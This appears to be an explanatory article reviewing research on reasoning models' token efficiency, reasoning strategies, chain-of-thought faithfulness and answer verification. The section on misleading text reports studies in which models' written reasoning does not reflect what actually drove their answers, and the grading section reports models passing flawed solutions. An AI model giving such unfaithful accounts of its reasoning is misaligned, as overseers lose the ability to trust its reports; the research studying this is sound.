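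Wani and colleagues collected 151 runs across seven benchmarks, each run testing one model configuration on one benchmark, and made 77 comparisons from them. They also followed some models from one effort setting to a higher one, always comparing with the same baseline. The benchmarks included GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and LiveCodeBench, which tests programming. Average scores were highest on AIME and low on MMLU-Pro.

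| Model and benchmark | Change in effort | Change in accuracy | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, AIME | medium to xhigh | +2.3 points | 8.05 | 3.76 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro | medium to xhigh | +1.5 points | 1.33 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench | medium to xhigh | −0.5 points | 3.27 | 0.98 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | high to max | −1.7 points | 0.68 | 0.23 |

The score fell in all seven such comparisons, including the five in which accuracy rose. A falling score means that tokens grew by a larger factor than the total gain in accuracy, though the extra effort may still have been useful. On AIME, the step to xhigh multiplied GPT-5.2's tokens by about 2.25 and added 2.3 points, which is roughly break-even by the paper's convention. On MMLU-Pro, the same step used almost six times the tokens and added 1.5 points. Small changes on AIME are uncertain because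 the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

Wani and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two benchmarks to the kind of task. In an AIME problem each step depends on the one before, so reasoning helps. They class MMLU-Pro as recall, and a model that doesn't know a fact can't usually recover it by reasoning for longer. This is plausible, but differences in room for improvement could produce the same pattern. A baseline that gets 88% right can gain at most 12 points, so at ten times the tokens its score can't exceed 1.2, while a baseline at 40% could reach 6. Wani and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave a correction for later work. Until then, a low score could mean either that a task doesn't benefit from reasoning or that models can mostly do it without reasoning.

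The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose reasoning adds 20 points and takes 4,000 tokens. The score is 2 against a baseline that writes 400 tokens but 1 against one that writes 200, although the reasoning model performed the same. Wani and colleagues dropped the Grok 4.20 pair from their averages because the non-reasoning version generated 870,000 tokens on a test where the reasoning version generated 48,000. Google's Gemini models have no non-reasoning versions, so the study compares them with the best non-reasoning model from any developer. The Gemini scores therefore mix the benefit of reasoning with every other difference between the two models.

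### Correct answers per 1,000 tokens

Kaiser and colleagues return to the plain ratio, which they use as a starting point for diagnosis:

token efficiency = 1,000 × accuracy ÷ average output tokens.

One measure is the total number of correct answers divided by the total number of tokens. Averaging a separate ratio for each question would give too much weight to short, lucky guesses.

The formulas disagree even about a single model. Applied to GPT-5.5's accuracy and token counts on OckBench, with all 37 settings as the comparison group for the Overthinking Score, they give:

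| Effort | Accuracy | Tokens | OckScore | Overthinking Score | Token Economy Score | Correct per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0% | 260 | 25.7 | 0.41 | (baseline) | 1.00 |
| Low | 75.0% | 1,603 | 73.5 | 0.85 | 7.9 | 0.47 |
| Medium | 86.0% | 4,692 | 82.2 | 0.91 | 3.3 | 0.18 |
| High | 88.5% | 10,018 | 81.6 | 0.90 | 1.6 | 0.09 |
| Xhigh | 90.0% | 13,271 | 81.6 | 0.89 | 1.3 | 0.07 |

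The best setting is xhigh by accuracy, medium by OckScore and the Overthinking Score, low by the Token Economy Score, and no reasoning by correct answers per token. The model is the same in every column, and the best setting changes only because the measures implicitly give different weight to token use.

Kaiser and colleagues avoid having to choose a price by splitting the ratio into parts. A truncated run never counts as correct, so a model has to finish before it can be right:

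accuracy = share of runs that finish × share of finished runs that are right.

Substituting this into the first formula gives

token efficiency = 1,000 × share that finish × share of those that are right ÷ average output tokens.

The split is exact, so when two models answer the same questions, the ratio of their efficiencies equals the product of the ratios of their factors. Calculating it requires only correctness scores, token counts and a record of which runs hit the token limit, so it also works for models with hidden reasoning traces.

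The logic puzzles on which o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76 and 0.75 come from CogniLoad, a benchmark that Kaiser and colleagues designed. The split shows how differently the two models reached those scores:

| | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Factor in o4-mini's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that finished | 98% | 77% | 1.27 |
| Finished runs that were right | 78% | 97% | 0.80 |
| Average output tokens | 6,232 | 14,416 | 2.31 |
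| Correct answers per 1,000 tokens | 0.123 | 0.052 | about 2.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about 25 of every 100 puzzles, and it hit the token limit on 23 of those. o4-mini missed about 24, and it finished with a wrong answer on 22 of those. A finished answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore much less likely to be wrong than one from o4-mini.

Kaiser and colleagues treat truncation as Gemini 2.5 Pro's main limit. Truncation explains the model's wrong answers well, but the length of its responses contributes more to its low efficiency. Even among finished runs with correct answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 11,817 tokens and o4-mini averaged 5,532. A higher token limit would probably have raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy, but the model would still have used about twice as many tokens as o4-mini.

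### Truncation and the token limit

A truncation rate depends on the test's token limit as much as on the model. Kaiser and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens for the question and output together, to fit the model with the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once). Other studies allow far fewer. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), an open-weight GLM model with 744 billion parameters scored 0% on AIME problems with an average of exactly 2,048 tokens. Since 2,048 is a common token limit, every run probably stopped there, so the score is almost no evidence of whether the model could solve the problems. When Srivastava and colleagues limited models to 1,024 tokens, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on elementary arithmetic fell from 86.5% to 35.2%.

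A larger token limit would not let every truncated run finish, because a model stuck in a loop would use up the extra tokens too. Kaiser and colleagues examined the last part of 7,568 truncated outputs on CogniLoad and found that about half of the short phrases in it were repeats. In one example, Phi-4-reasoning-plus worked out whether a character's underwear had changed colour by listing nearly 50 rules in a row that "didn't" change it.

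### Allowing for the work a question requires

A long output may reflect a long problem, so Kaiser and colleagues divide each output's length by the amount of work the question requires. A CogniLoad puzzle describes several people, gives a series of statements, such as that everyone wearing green socks puts on a red hat, and then asks about one person. An efficient solver would check each statement's conditions against that person and make the changes that apply, so the work is the number of conditions plus the number of those changes. If a puzzle has 20 statements with two conditions each, and five of the statements apply and make two changes each, the work is 40 + 10 = 50 units. A model that writes 1,000 tokens on it uses 20 tokens per unit.

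By this measure, o3 used 20 tokens per unit, o4-mini 24 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 53. Across all 25 models, the figure ranged from 14 to 127.

Multiplying the average work by the average tokens per unit does not quite give the average length, because models may spend more or less per unit on larger puzzles. Kaiser and colleagues add a correction factor, which they call coupling:

average length = average work × average tokens per unit × coupling.

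Coupling is 0.52 for o4-mini and 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both values are below 1, so both models used fewer tokens per unit on larger puzzles, to a similar extent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's outputs were 2.3 times as long as o4-mini's. Tokens per unit account for a factor of 2.2 and coupling for only 1.06, so the extra length did not come mainly from a few large puzzles.

The count is harder to make on other benchmarks. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Kaiser and colleagues use the number of steps in the model solution. For ProofWriter, a test of logical deduction, they use the depth of the proof, and for the ZebraLogic puzzles the number of clues. Units on different benchmarks therefore have no fixed relation to each other. Where no count exists, they use the length of a correct answer from the most efficient model that produced one. Ranking models by tokens per unit gave almost the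 same order with this substitute as with the direct counts (correlations of 0.94 to 1.00). But a single model supplied the standard for between 69% and 98% of the questions on each benchmark, so adding a more concise model could change every figure.

These measures still don't account for how much computation each token takes. On GSM8K, ranking models by correct answers per second and by correct answers per token gave very different orders, with a correlation of 0.27, but on ProofWriter the correlation was 0.90. For this reason, *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) uses computation per correct answer, which can be calculated when a model's size is public.

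### Whether efficiency carries over between benchmarks

Reporting a model's token efficiency would be of little use if it reflected only the particular questions the model was given. Kaiser and colleagues ranked 14 open-weight models on each of their four benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs, using a correlation in which 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Pair of benchmarks | Efficiency (95% interval) | Accuracy (95% interval) |
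|---|---|---|
| CogniLoad and GSM8K | 0.88 (0.72 to 0.98) | 0.59 (0.04 to 0.93) |
| CogniLoad and ProofWriter | 0.71 (0.41 to 0.91) | 0.33 (−0.27 to 0.70) |
| CogniLoad and ZebraLogic | 0.50 (−0.10 to 0.94) | 0.35 (−0.25 to 0.88) |
| GSM8K and ProofWriter | 0.78 (0.46 to 0.96) | 0.30 (−0.36 to 0.71) |
| GSM8K and ZebraLogic | 0.42 (−0.09 to 0.83) | 0.78 (0.57 to 0.92) |
| ProofWriter and ZebraLogic | 0.58 (0.14 to 0.88) | 0.29 (−0.30 to 0.76) |

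The median correlation is 0.644 for efficiency and 0.343 for accuracy. Efficiency had the higher correlation in five of the six pairs, which suggests that wordiness is a fairly general trait of a model, but the intervals are too wide to conclude that it is more general than accuracy. With only 14 models, two of the six efficiency correlations and four of the six accuracy correlations are compatible with no relation. The study left commercial models out of this comparison because of their cost.

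### What one number conceals

Models with nearly the same token efficiency can have very little else in common. These five come from the CogniLoad results:

| Model | Correct per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy | Finished | Right when finished | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.126 | 58% | 100% | 58% | 4,592 |
| o4-mini | 0.123 | 76% | 98% | 78% | 6,232 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 0.031 | 35% | 100% | 35% | 11,060 |
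| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.031 | 46% | 79% | 58% | 15,046 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 0.030 | 6% | 100% | 6% | 2,048 |

The DeepSeek model has a slightly better ratio than o4-mini because it uses fewer tokens, even though it solves 18 fewer puzzles in every hundred. EXAONE-Deep-32B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus tie at a quarter of that ratio. EXAONE finishes all the puzzles but gets most of them wrong, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus runs out of tokens on a fifth of them.

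Kaiser and colleagues use the split to sort low efficiency into three kinds of failure. A logic-limited model finishes but often gives a wrong answer. A context-limited model is usually right when it finishes but often hits the token limit first. A verbosity-limited model gets its answers right but uses far more tokens than the work requires. Each diagnosis suggests a different remedy: better training in reasoning for the first, detecting loops or managing the token limit for the second, and shorter outputs for the third. Shortening a logic-limited model's output would raise its efficiency without correcting its wrong answers. Real models often combine these problems. EXAONE, for example, has low accuracy and also uses 69 tokens per unit of work.

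The diagnosis depends on an accurate record of which runs were truncated. A 2,048-token limit very likely cut off nearly every run of MiMo-7B-RL, a small model from Xiaomi, because its outputs average 2,048 tokens when it is wrong and 2,045 when it is right. The study lists the model as brief, always finishing and almost always wrong, which makes it look like a clear case of poor logic. If the limit did cut off these runs, the study recorded them incorrectly as finished, and the model's 6% accuracy is mostly a result of truncation.

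Even with accurate records, the split measures how much a model wrote, not what it wrote. For the 12 models with readable traces, Kaiser and colleagues added a crude test of repetition by compressing the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. The traces of the smallest DeepSeek model shrank to 5% of their length and those of GLM-4.5-air to 26%, so more of the DeepSeek model's output was repetitive. Compression can't distinguish a check that finds an error from one that only repeats earlier reasoning in new words.

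## Whether equal scores hide different ways of working

The second premise of the argument for reporting cost is that when models with equal scores use different numbers of tokens, this is partly because they work in different ways. Testing this premise requires a way to tell whether two different texts use the same strategy, meaning the sequence of steps that produces the answer.

A competition problem shows what counts as a move. How many different towers eight cubes high can a child build from two red cubes, three blue and four green, leaving one cube out? One solution puts the leftover cube on top. Each tower then matches exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, so the answer is 9! ÷ (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260. Another solution counts the towers separately by the colour of the leftover cube and adds 280 for red, 420 for blue and 560 for green to get the same total.

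Those are two strategies. Length doesn't distinguish them, because a model could use 2,000 tokens restating the first or 150 on the second. Style, such as how often a model writes "wait", doesn't distinguish them either. A model can also follow a strategy and still make mistakes. If it sorts by colour and miscalculates one case, it has still used the second strategy.

### Two correct traces of one puzzle

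*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, by Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, turns a trace into a graph of claims and deductions. The detailed results come from Tents, a grid puzzle in which the solver places a tent beside each tree, given the number of tents in each row and column. Suppose a trace contains the statements that a tree stands in the bottom-left corner and that its tent must therefore be directly above it or directly to its right. The next statements are that column 2 has no tents and that the tent is therefore above the tree. Each statement becomes a node, and arrows run from the premises to the conclusion. One language model extracts the claims, another identifies the arrows between them, and a program checks most of the claims against the puzzle.

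The efficiency score measures how concentrated this graph is. Imagine pouring water in equal amounts into every claim that has no premises. Each claim passes its water on, in equal shares, to the claims that follow from it, and the water drains away at claims that lead nowhere. The entropy H measures how evenly the total flow is spread over the claims. The score is

efficiency = (ln N − H) ÷ (ln N − ln S),

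where N is the number of claims in the graph and S is the smallest number that states the solution. If the flow is spread evenly over all N claims, H equals ln N and the score is 0. If it is spread evenly over only S claims, the score is 1. In an invented graph with 100 claims and a five-claim solution, flow spread evenly over 20 claims would score ln 5 ÷ ln 20, or 0.54.

Berdoz and colleagues show two traces in which Qwen3 235B solves the same Tents puzzle. The researchers' conference slides give the traces' scores as 0.059 and 0.362. In the invented graph, those scores would mean flow spread evenly over about 84 claims and about 34, respectively. Both traces would count as correct in an accuracy table, although the more diffuse one, at 0.059, scored about the same as the average of ten failed traces (0.055).

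The pair is good evidence that equal results can come from different reasoning, but not that models differ, because the same model produced both traces. Its reasoning can be focused in one trace and diffuse in another by chance alone. A low score doesn't prove a different strategy either, since a diffuse trace may contain the same deductions as a focused one plus many detours.

The graphs are also imperfect. When Berdoz and colleagues inspected 200 deductions by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the rest lacked a premise. The scores also depend heavily on whether the claims that state the final solution are included. Three sample traces scored between 0.82 and 0.95 with those claims and about 0.15 without them, so only scores calculated in the same way are comparable.

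Across 85 solved puzzles from three models, this score had almost no correlation with token count, but the correlation differed by model. It was about −0.40 for both Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 and +0.18 for Kimi K2, though only Qwen3's was statistically significant. Longer traces may therefore be somewhat more diffuse in some models.

Researchers also disagree on what the graph of good reasoning looks like. In the Tents traces, larger and wider graphs contained a higher share of false claims. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (2025) found that, across models and prompting methods, higher accuracy was associated with more exploration and branching. These results may not conflict, because the studies build their graphs differently and harder puzzles produce larger graphs.

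### How many methods a model can find

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring strategy itself in *Beyond Accuracy: Evaluating Strategy Diversity in LLM Mathematical Reasoning*. They took 80 problems from American mathematics competitions, including the cube towers, and collected the solutions people had posted on the Art of Problem Solving website. They grouped these solutions by the step that makes the problem solvable, ignoring differences in algebra, order of calculation or explanation, and found 217 human strategies.

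Four models solved each problem once in the ordinary way. In a separate run, they solved it again with an instruction to use several distinct strategies.

| Model | Problems right, one solution requested | Distinct valid strategies | Share of the 217 human strategies found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80 of 80 | 184 | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 of 80 | 152 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77 of 80 | 151 | 60% |
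| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 of 80 | 110 | 46% |

The accuracy scores are within five percentage points of each other, but Gemini found two-thirds more strategies than Claude. The models also differed in which strategies they found. Together they found 175 of the human strategies, 25 more than Gemini alone, and they produced 50 valid strategies that were not in the human collection. They did best in algebra, where together they missed one of 37 human strategies, and worst in geometry, where they missed 15 of 53.

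More attempts helped only up to a point. When Yang and colleagues ran the test three times on 20 of the problems, even the best model found only 39 of 55 human strategies.

The comparison with people overstates the models' shortfall, because the human total pools the work of a whole community and few individuals would think of every solution on the site. Claude's low count may also be partly due to the instruction to give several solutions, since its accuracy fell to 86% when it had to do so.

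The study's main limitation for judging efficiency is that it measures which strategies a model can list on request, but not which one it uses when someone only wants the answer, or how many tokens each one takes. Deciding which strategies count as distinct also takes judgement. For example, GPT-5.4 solved the cube problem by starting from all 6,561 possible colourings of an eight-cube tower and subtracting those that used too many cubes of a colour. The coders classed this as the same strategy as sorting by the leftover colour, but another mathematician might disagree.

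### What models spend their tokens on

A coarser method sorts the sentences of a trace by purpose. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses eight categories, most of them from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. GPT-5 labeled about 411,000 sentences that 15 models wrote while working on 100 problems. GPT-5's labels matched human ones 86% of the time. The table shows four of the categories for five of the models.

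| Model | Average tokens | Carrying out steps | Analysing | Exploring | Verifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9,250 | 36% | 31% | 9% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 12,931 | 37% | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 9,957 | 38% | 28% | 12% | 9% |
| Phi-4 | 1,316 | 64% | 16% | 0.2% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 690 | 41% | 23% | 3% | 5% |

Reasoning models work differently from models that answer directly. Phi-4 hardly explores, while its reasoning version uses a fifth of its tokens on exploration and verification. The differences among reasoning models are small, though. All seven with readable traces used 34% to 38% of their tokens on carrying out steps and 9% to 12% on verifying. The longest traces averaged 46% more tokens than the shortest, but their tokens were divided in much the same way.

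This counts against the premise, at least for open-weight models, but not decisively. The categories are so broad that both solutions to the cube problem could have the same profile. Similar profiles may also result from similar training. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, has nearly the same profile as R1.

Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, compared correct runs with incorrect ones. Their benchmark, HorizonMath, has 113 problems, all but ten of them unsolved when they compiled it. They divided the traces of open-weight models into planning, exploring, pursuing a path, verifying, finding errors and backtracking. Correct runs had a larger share of their tokens in planning and verification and a smaller share in exploration. Incorrect runs were also longer. GLM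 5.1 averaged 62,100 tokens when wrong and 18,200 when right.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. The three models whose traces Wang and colleagues describe in detail solved only six problems between them, all from the ten that people had already solved. The correct runs therefore came from easier problems on average, and difficulty alone could explain much of the contrast. One of the paper's examples also doesn't fit the pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro used 94,254 tokens on a problem it got wrong and 18,599 on one it got right, and it used most of the extra tokens to pursue a path rather than to explore.

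*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) found a small difference in the same direction in a larger set of traces, where verification's share was 2.1 percentage points lower in incorrect model traces than in correct ones. A difference of that size is useful for studying models across many traces, but it is almost no help in judging whether a particular answer is right.

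### Why the text may mislead

The main objection to the premise is that neither a token count nor a correct answer identifies the strategy a model used. Five hundred tokens on the cube problem could contain the insight about the leftover cube, a recalled solution or a guess. In one failed HorizonMath run, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro tried several combinations of constants, wrote "I'm going to fail" and submitted a formula it called a guess.

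Reading the trace helps only if the trace is faithful, meaning it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Several experiments show that traces may be unfaithful.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested models by asking for the same comparison in both directions. Asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no in 198 of 200 runs, correctly reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In the example printed in the paper, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks plausible alone, but together they suggest that the model was leaning towards "no" before it produced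 its reasons.

Such contradictions were uncommon. Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a question may simply change which facts a model recalls. Trace length had almost no correlation with the contradictions (r = 0.009), so a token count would not have helped to find them.

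A model can also produce similar text through different internal processes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a probe, a small program, to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer near the start of the trace, well before a second model could predict it from the text. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, the probe's and the second model's predictions improved together. Both sets of traces read like step-by-step working, but DeepSeek-R1 seems to have needed the steps much more for the hard questions. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found frequent mismatches of this kind between the text and the internal process in nine open-weight models.

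The importance of a single step is hard to judge from its wording. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted traces from each step many times and counted how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice suspected that it had made a mistake, in almost the same words. The first check did not change the chance of reaching its final, correct answer, but the second uncovered a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%. Both checks would count as verification in a table of token shares. Language models used as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of the best performance the data allowed.

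*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports the clearest separation between answers and traces. Models were trained on school mathematics problems whose traces had been swapped with those of unrelated problems. They still correctly answered 82% of problems like those in their training, but never wrote a valid trace. The set-up was artificial and used synthetic data, and the models may still have done useful computation despite their invalid traces. But the result shows that a model can give a correct answer even when its written working doesn't lead to it.

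### Changing the problem and watching the response

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency*, argue that any record of a finished run can leave it unclear how the model worked. Accuracy shows that the model solved the task, and a trace shows what it wrote. Token counts and other resource figures show how much it used to reach the answer, but they can't distinguish better reasoning from a larger search. Kim and Kim propose changing something the reasoning should depend on and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

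One test varies an ARC-AGI puzzle in which coloured pixels drop down their columns. The first variant adds a grey background but keeps the rule, and the second requires connected pixels to drop as a single object. A model that has learned the rule should apply it despite the background and change its method for the connected pixels. Passing only one variant is weak evidence that a model has learned the rule, because a model that ignores every change passes the first and one that changes its method after any change may pass the second.

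An evaluator could treat the cube problem in the same way. Changing the colours should make no difference. But if the tower is seven cubes high, two cubes are left over. When their colours differ, they can go on top in two orders, so the formula for nine cubes counts those towers twice. The correct answer falls to 805, but a model that has only memorised the trick may well give 1,260 again. This change would reveal more about how the model got its first answer than its token count would.

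The other test changes the evidence partway through a task. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent may believe that it can move a white endpoint but that a dark-grey one is fixed. Clicking the grey endpoint then swaps the two roles. Kim and Kim propose restarting the agent several times from the same moment, each time giving it either this contradictory evidence, confirming evidence, irrelevant evidence or nothing new. An agent that reasons from evidence should revise its belief only when it sees the contradictory evidence, and should change only the part about the grey endpoint. An agent that just keeps clicking may still win the game through search.

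The proposal so far offers an argument and worked examples but no results from models. Its tests are also hard to build, since a change meant to be superficial may make a problem harder. Even a clear result would describe the model's behaviour without identifying the internal mechanism behind it. Kim and Kim still want evaluators to fix or report how many tokens and attempts a model is allowed, because otherwise a model that tries more often could look like one that learns from its mistakes.

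Nwadike and colleagues recommend a related test that alters the trace instead of the problem. If the answer stays the same when an evaluator changes important steps, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it. The two tests measure different things, since a model may depend on its written steps and still fail to revise them when the evidence changes.

### How much of the premise survives

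Equal scores can come from different ways of working. The two Tents traces differ in structure, and the four models in the competition study differ in the methods they can find. It is still uncertain whether a difference in token use reflects different ways of working.

Two findings suggest that equal scores sometimes hide different ways of working. Tents traces with more checking and side claims relative to claims that supported the solution tended to contain more tokens (r = 0.53). Li and colleagues found that methods for making reasoning models more concise mainly remove checking and the loops from checking back to earlier work, so a shorter trace from such a model reflects a change in how it works as well as fewer words.

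Both findings come from open-weight models with readable traces, and neither explains a gap between two particular models, such as the 26-fold one between GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Explaining such a gap would require comparing the models' steps on the same questions, and OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's traces. The premise is therefore plausible as a general tendency but unproven for most of the commercial models people compare. A large gap in tokens is a good reason to investigate how two models work, and researchers can run tests that change the problem even when the traces are hidden. If the extra tokens turn out to be checking, their value depends on the kind of check, since a quick test of an answer and a complete second solution can differ greatly in length and in the errors they catch.

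## Checking an answer or working it out again

The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding them by trial division takes twenty-four divisions, by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes up to the smaller factor, 89, but checking the answer 89 × 97 takes only one multiplication.

Some cheap checks miss errors. Suppose a calculator reports that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137. The product 4 × 28 ends in 2, and adding 15 gives a number ending in 7, so 137 passes a test of its last digit. The correct answer is 127. The same test would have caught 138. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use this example to introduce a study of what models do with answers that come from a tool or a user. A model can respond to such an answer in four ways:

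| Response | Example | Work needed | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete check | Multiply 89 by 97 | Often far less than solving | None |
| Partial check | Test the last digit of 137 | Very little | Any that pass the test |
| Re-derivation | Calculate 4 × 28 + 15 again | About as much as solving | Any that the second attempt repeats |
| Plain acceptance | Use 137 | None | All |

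The value of a partial check depends on where the errors come from. A last-digit test catches about 90% of wrong whole numbers picked at random, but none from a source whose mistakes are always in the tens column. The type of question also limits which checks are possible. Substituting a proposed solution back into a set of linear equations checks it completely. For many word problems, the only quick test is whether the answer is a plausible size.

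### How much a check can save

For some problems, checking an answer takes far less time than working it out again. *Probing Structural Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models with Algebraic Trapdoors* (2026) describes two problems that took a Gemini model 30 seconds each and a GPT model 14 to 16 minutes, while a program could check an answer in about a millisecond. On a harder problem, the GPT model ran for 152 minutes, used about 1.5 million tokens at a cost of about $5, and got the answer wrong. A language model's check would save less than the program's, because the model has to write it out in tokens.

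How much work a check takes also depends on the error. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) uses questions for which the shortest refutation of a wrong answer is known. In its puzzles on a seven-by-seven grid, one step is enough to refute some wrong answers, while others take 16. In its systems of equations, a single substitution is enough to refute a wrong answer, whether there are four unknowns or eight.

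Checking a written solution takes more work than checking only the final answer, and can use more tokens than solving the problem. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a system that examines the steps of a solution and then either certifies the answer or declines to. The system used an average of 44,761 output tokens per problem, compared with 5,284 for one attempt at solving it. On the GPQA science questions, 56.3% of the initial answers were right. The system certified answers to 35% of the questions, and 87.6% of those were right. Part of that improvement may come from certifying easier questions, whose answers are more likely to be both correct and easy to certify.

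### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Most tests of checking can't show whether a model examined a solution or solved the problem again, because both methods usually lead to the same verdict. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, separated the two by giving models solutions with correct answers but flawed reasoning. A model will pass such a solution if it solves the problem itself and compares answers, but it may find the flaw if it follows the steps.

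They took school and competition mathematics problems with sound solutions and introduced one of four flaws into each, producing 1,001 flawed solutions. In some, they deleted a premise from the question, so that the solution relied on a fact the question no longer gave. In others, they shuffled the steps or removed an essential one. For the rest, a language model wrote a circular argument. In one problem, Jeff has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The circular solution cites a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and concludes that there must be 20 trucks because 20 is the number that fits.

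Sun and colleagues had nine reasoning models, most at a high effort setting, and 195 people grade solutions from 0 to 3, using the same instructions and marked examples. They counted a grade as correct if a sound solution received 3 or a flawed one received less than 3. Both groups also solved problems and, as controls, graded sound solutions with right answers and flawed solutions with wrong answers.

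| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | 94.7% or higher | 80.8% |
| Grading sound reasoning with a right answer | 90.5% or higher | 83.1% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 97.4% or higher | 80.3% |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

When grading flawed solutions that reached the right answer, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, at 25.2%. GPT 5 scored 51.6%, DeepSeek R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The models were much less accurate at this kind of grading than at solving, while people were only 6.3 percentage points less accurate.

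The best models still scored higher than people, but the two groups graded different sets. People saw only problems derived from GSM8K, while the models also graded solutions to harder competition problems and did worse on those. The drop in scores within each group is therefore better evidence than a comparison between the groups.

The results also depend on how strict a grader should be. Some teachers would give full marks to a shuffled solution because it contains all the right calculations, although the instructions included a shuffled example that scored only 1. People performed close to chance on solutions with a missing step. Most models caught circular arguments, which are much harder to excuse. Some of the models' low scores may therefore come from grading presentation leniently rather than from missing the flaw.

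### Solving first or tracing the steps

To find out how the models graded, Sun and colleagues sorted the models' traces, or summaries where the full trace was hidden, into two workflows. In independent solving, the model solves the problem itself and compares its result with the solution it is grading. In step tracing, it goes through that solution line by line. Of the 100 traces they labelled by hand, 38 showed independent solving and 62 step tracing.

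One of the shuffled solutions is for a problem about a 52-hour television show. Jake watches 12 hours on Monday, 4 on Tuesday and 6 on Wednesday, then half that total on Thursday, and the task is to find how many hours are left for Friday. GPT-5.4 recalculated each day's viewing, confirmed the answer of 19 and gave full marks. Its only comment was that the order of the steps was "not ideal".

Step tracing can fail too. In another problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution subtracts 20 from 60 to get 40, then gives the distance between the stops as 25 miles without subtracting the 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but treated it as work the student had done without writing it down, and gave full marks.

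The split of 38 to 62 is only a rough estimate. Claude Haiku 5.5, which classified the full set of traces, agreed with the human labels on workflow in 73 of the 100 cases and classified 47 traces as independent solving. Its instructions defined independent solving as solving the problem and then glossing over the student's steps, so part of the link between solving first and missing the flaw comes from the definition.

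An experiment on four open-weight models provides stronger evidence that the answer influences the grade. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that the models had passed and raised the final answer by one, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them, so a correct answer had clearly helped these solutions pass. However, the models had not necessarily found the original flaw, because the altered answer was a new error. In one example, the model rejected the solution only because it contained 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵.

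People spent less time grading than solving, but models used more tokens to grade flawed solutions with right answers than to solve the problems. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that such grading is difficult for models. But a model would also use more tokens if it solved the problem and then commented on each step. Either way, a long grading trace is poor evidence of a careful check, since the models wrote more on the task where they made the most mistakes.

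### When the checker's own solution is wrong

A model that checks an answer by solving the problem again can also reject a correct one. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. In case studies, the judging models tended to write their own solutions for comparison. As problems became harder, those solutions contained more mistakes and the models rejected more correct answers. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

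Wrong solutions were hardest to detect when they came from strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues found that weaker models more often contradict themselves or make other visible mistakes. A stronger model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, so the later steps show few signs of the error. Most of the models in the study are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but current models could still make both kinds of error.

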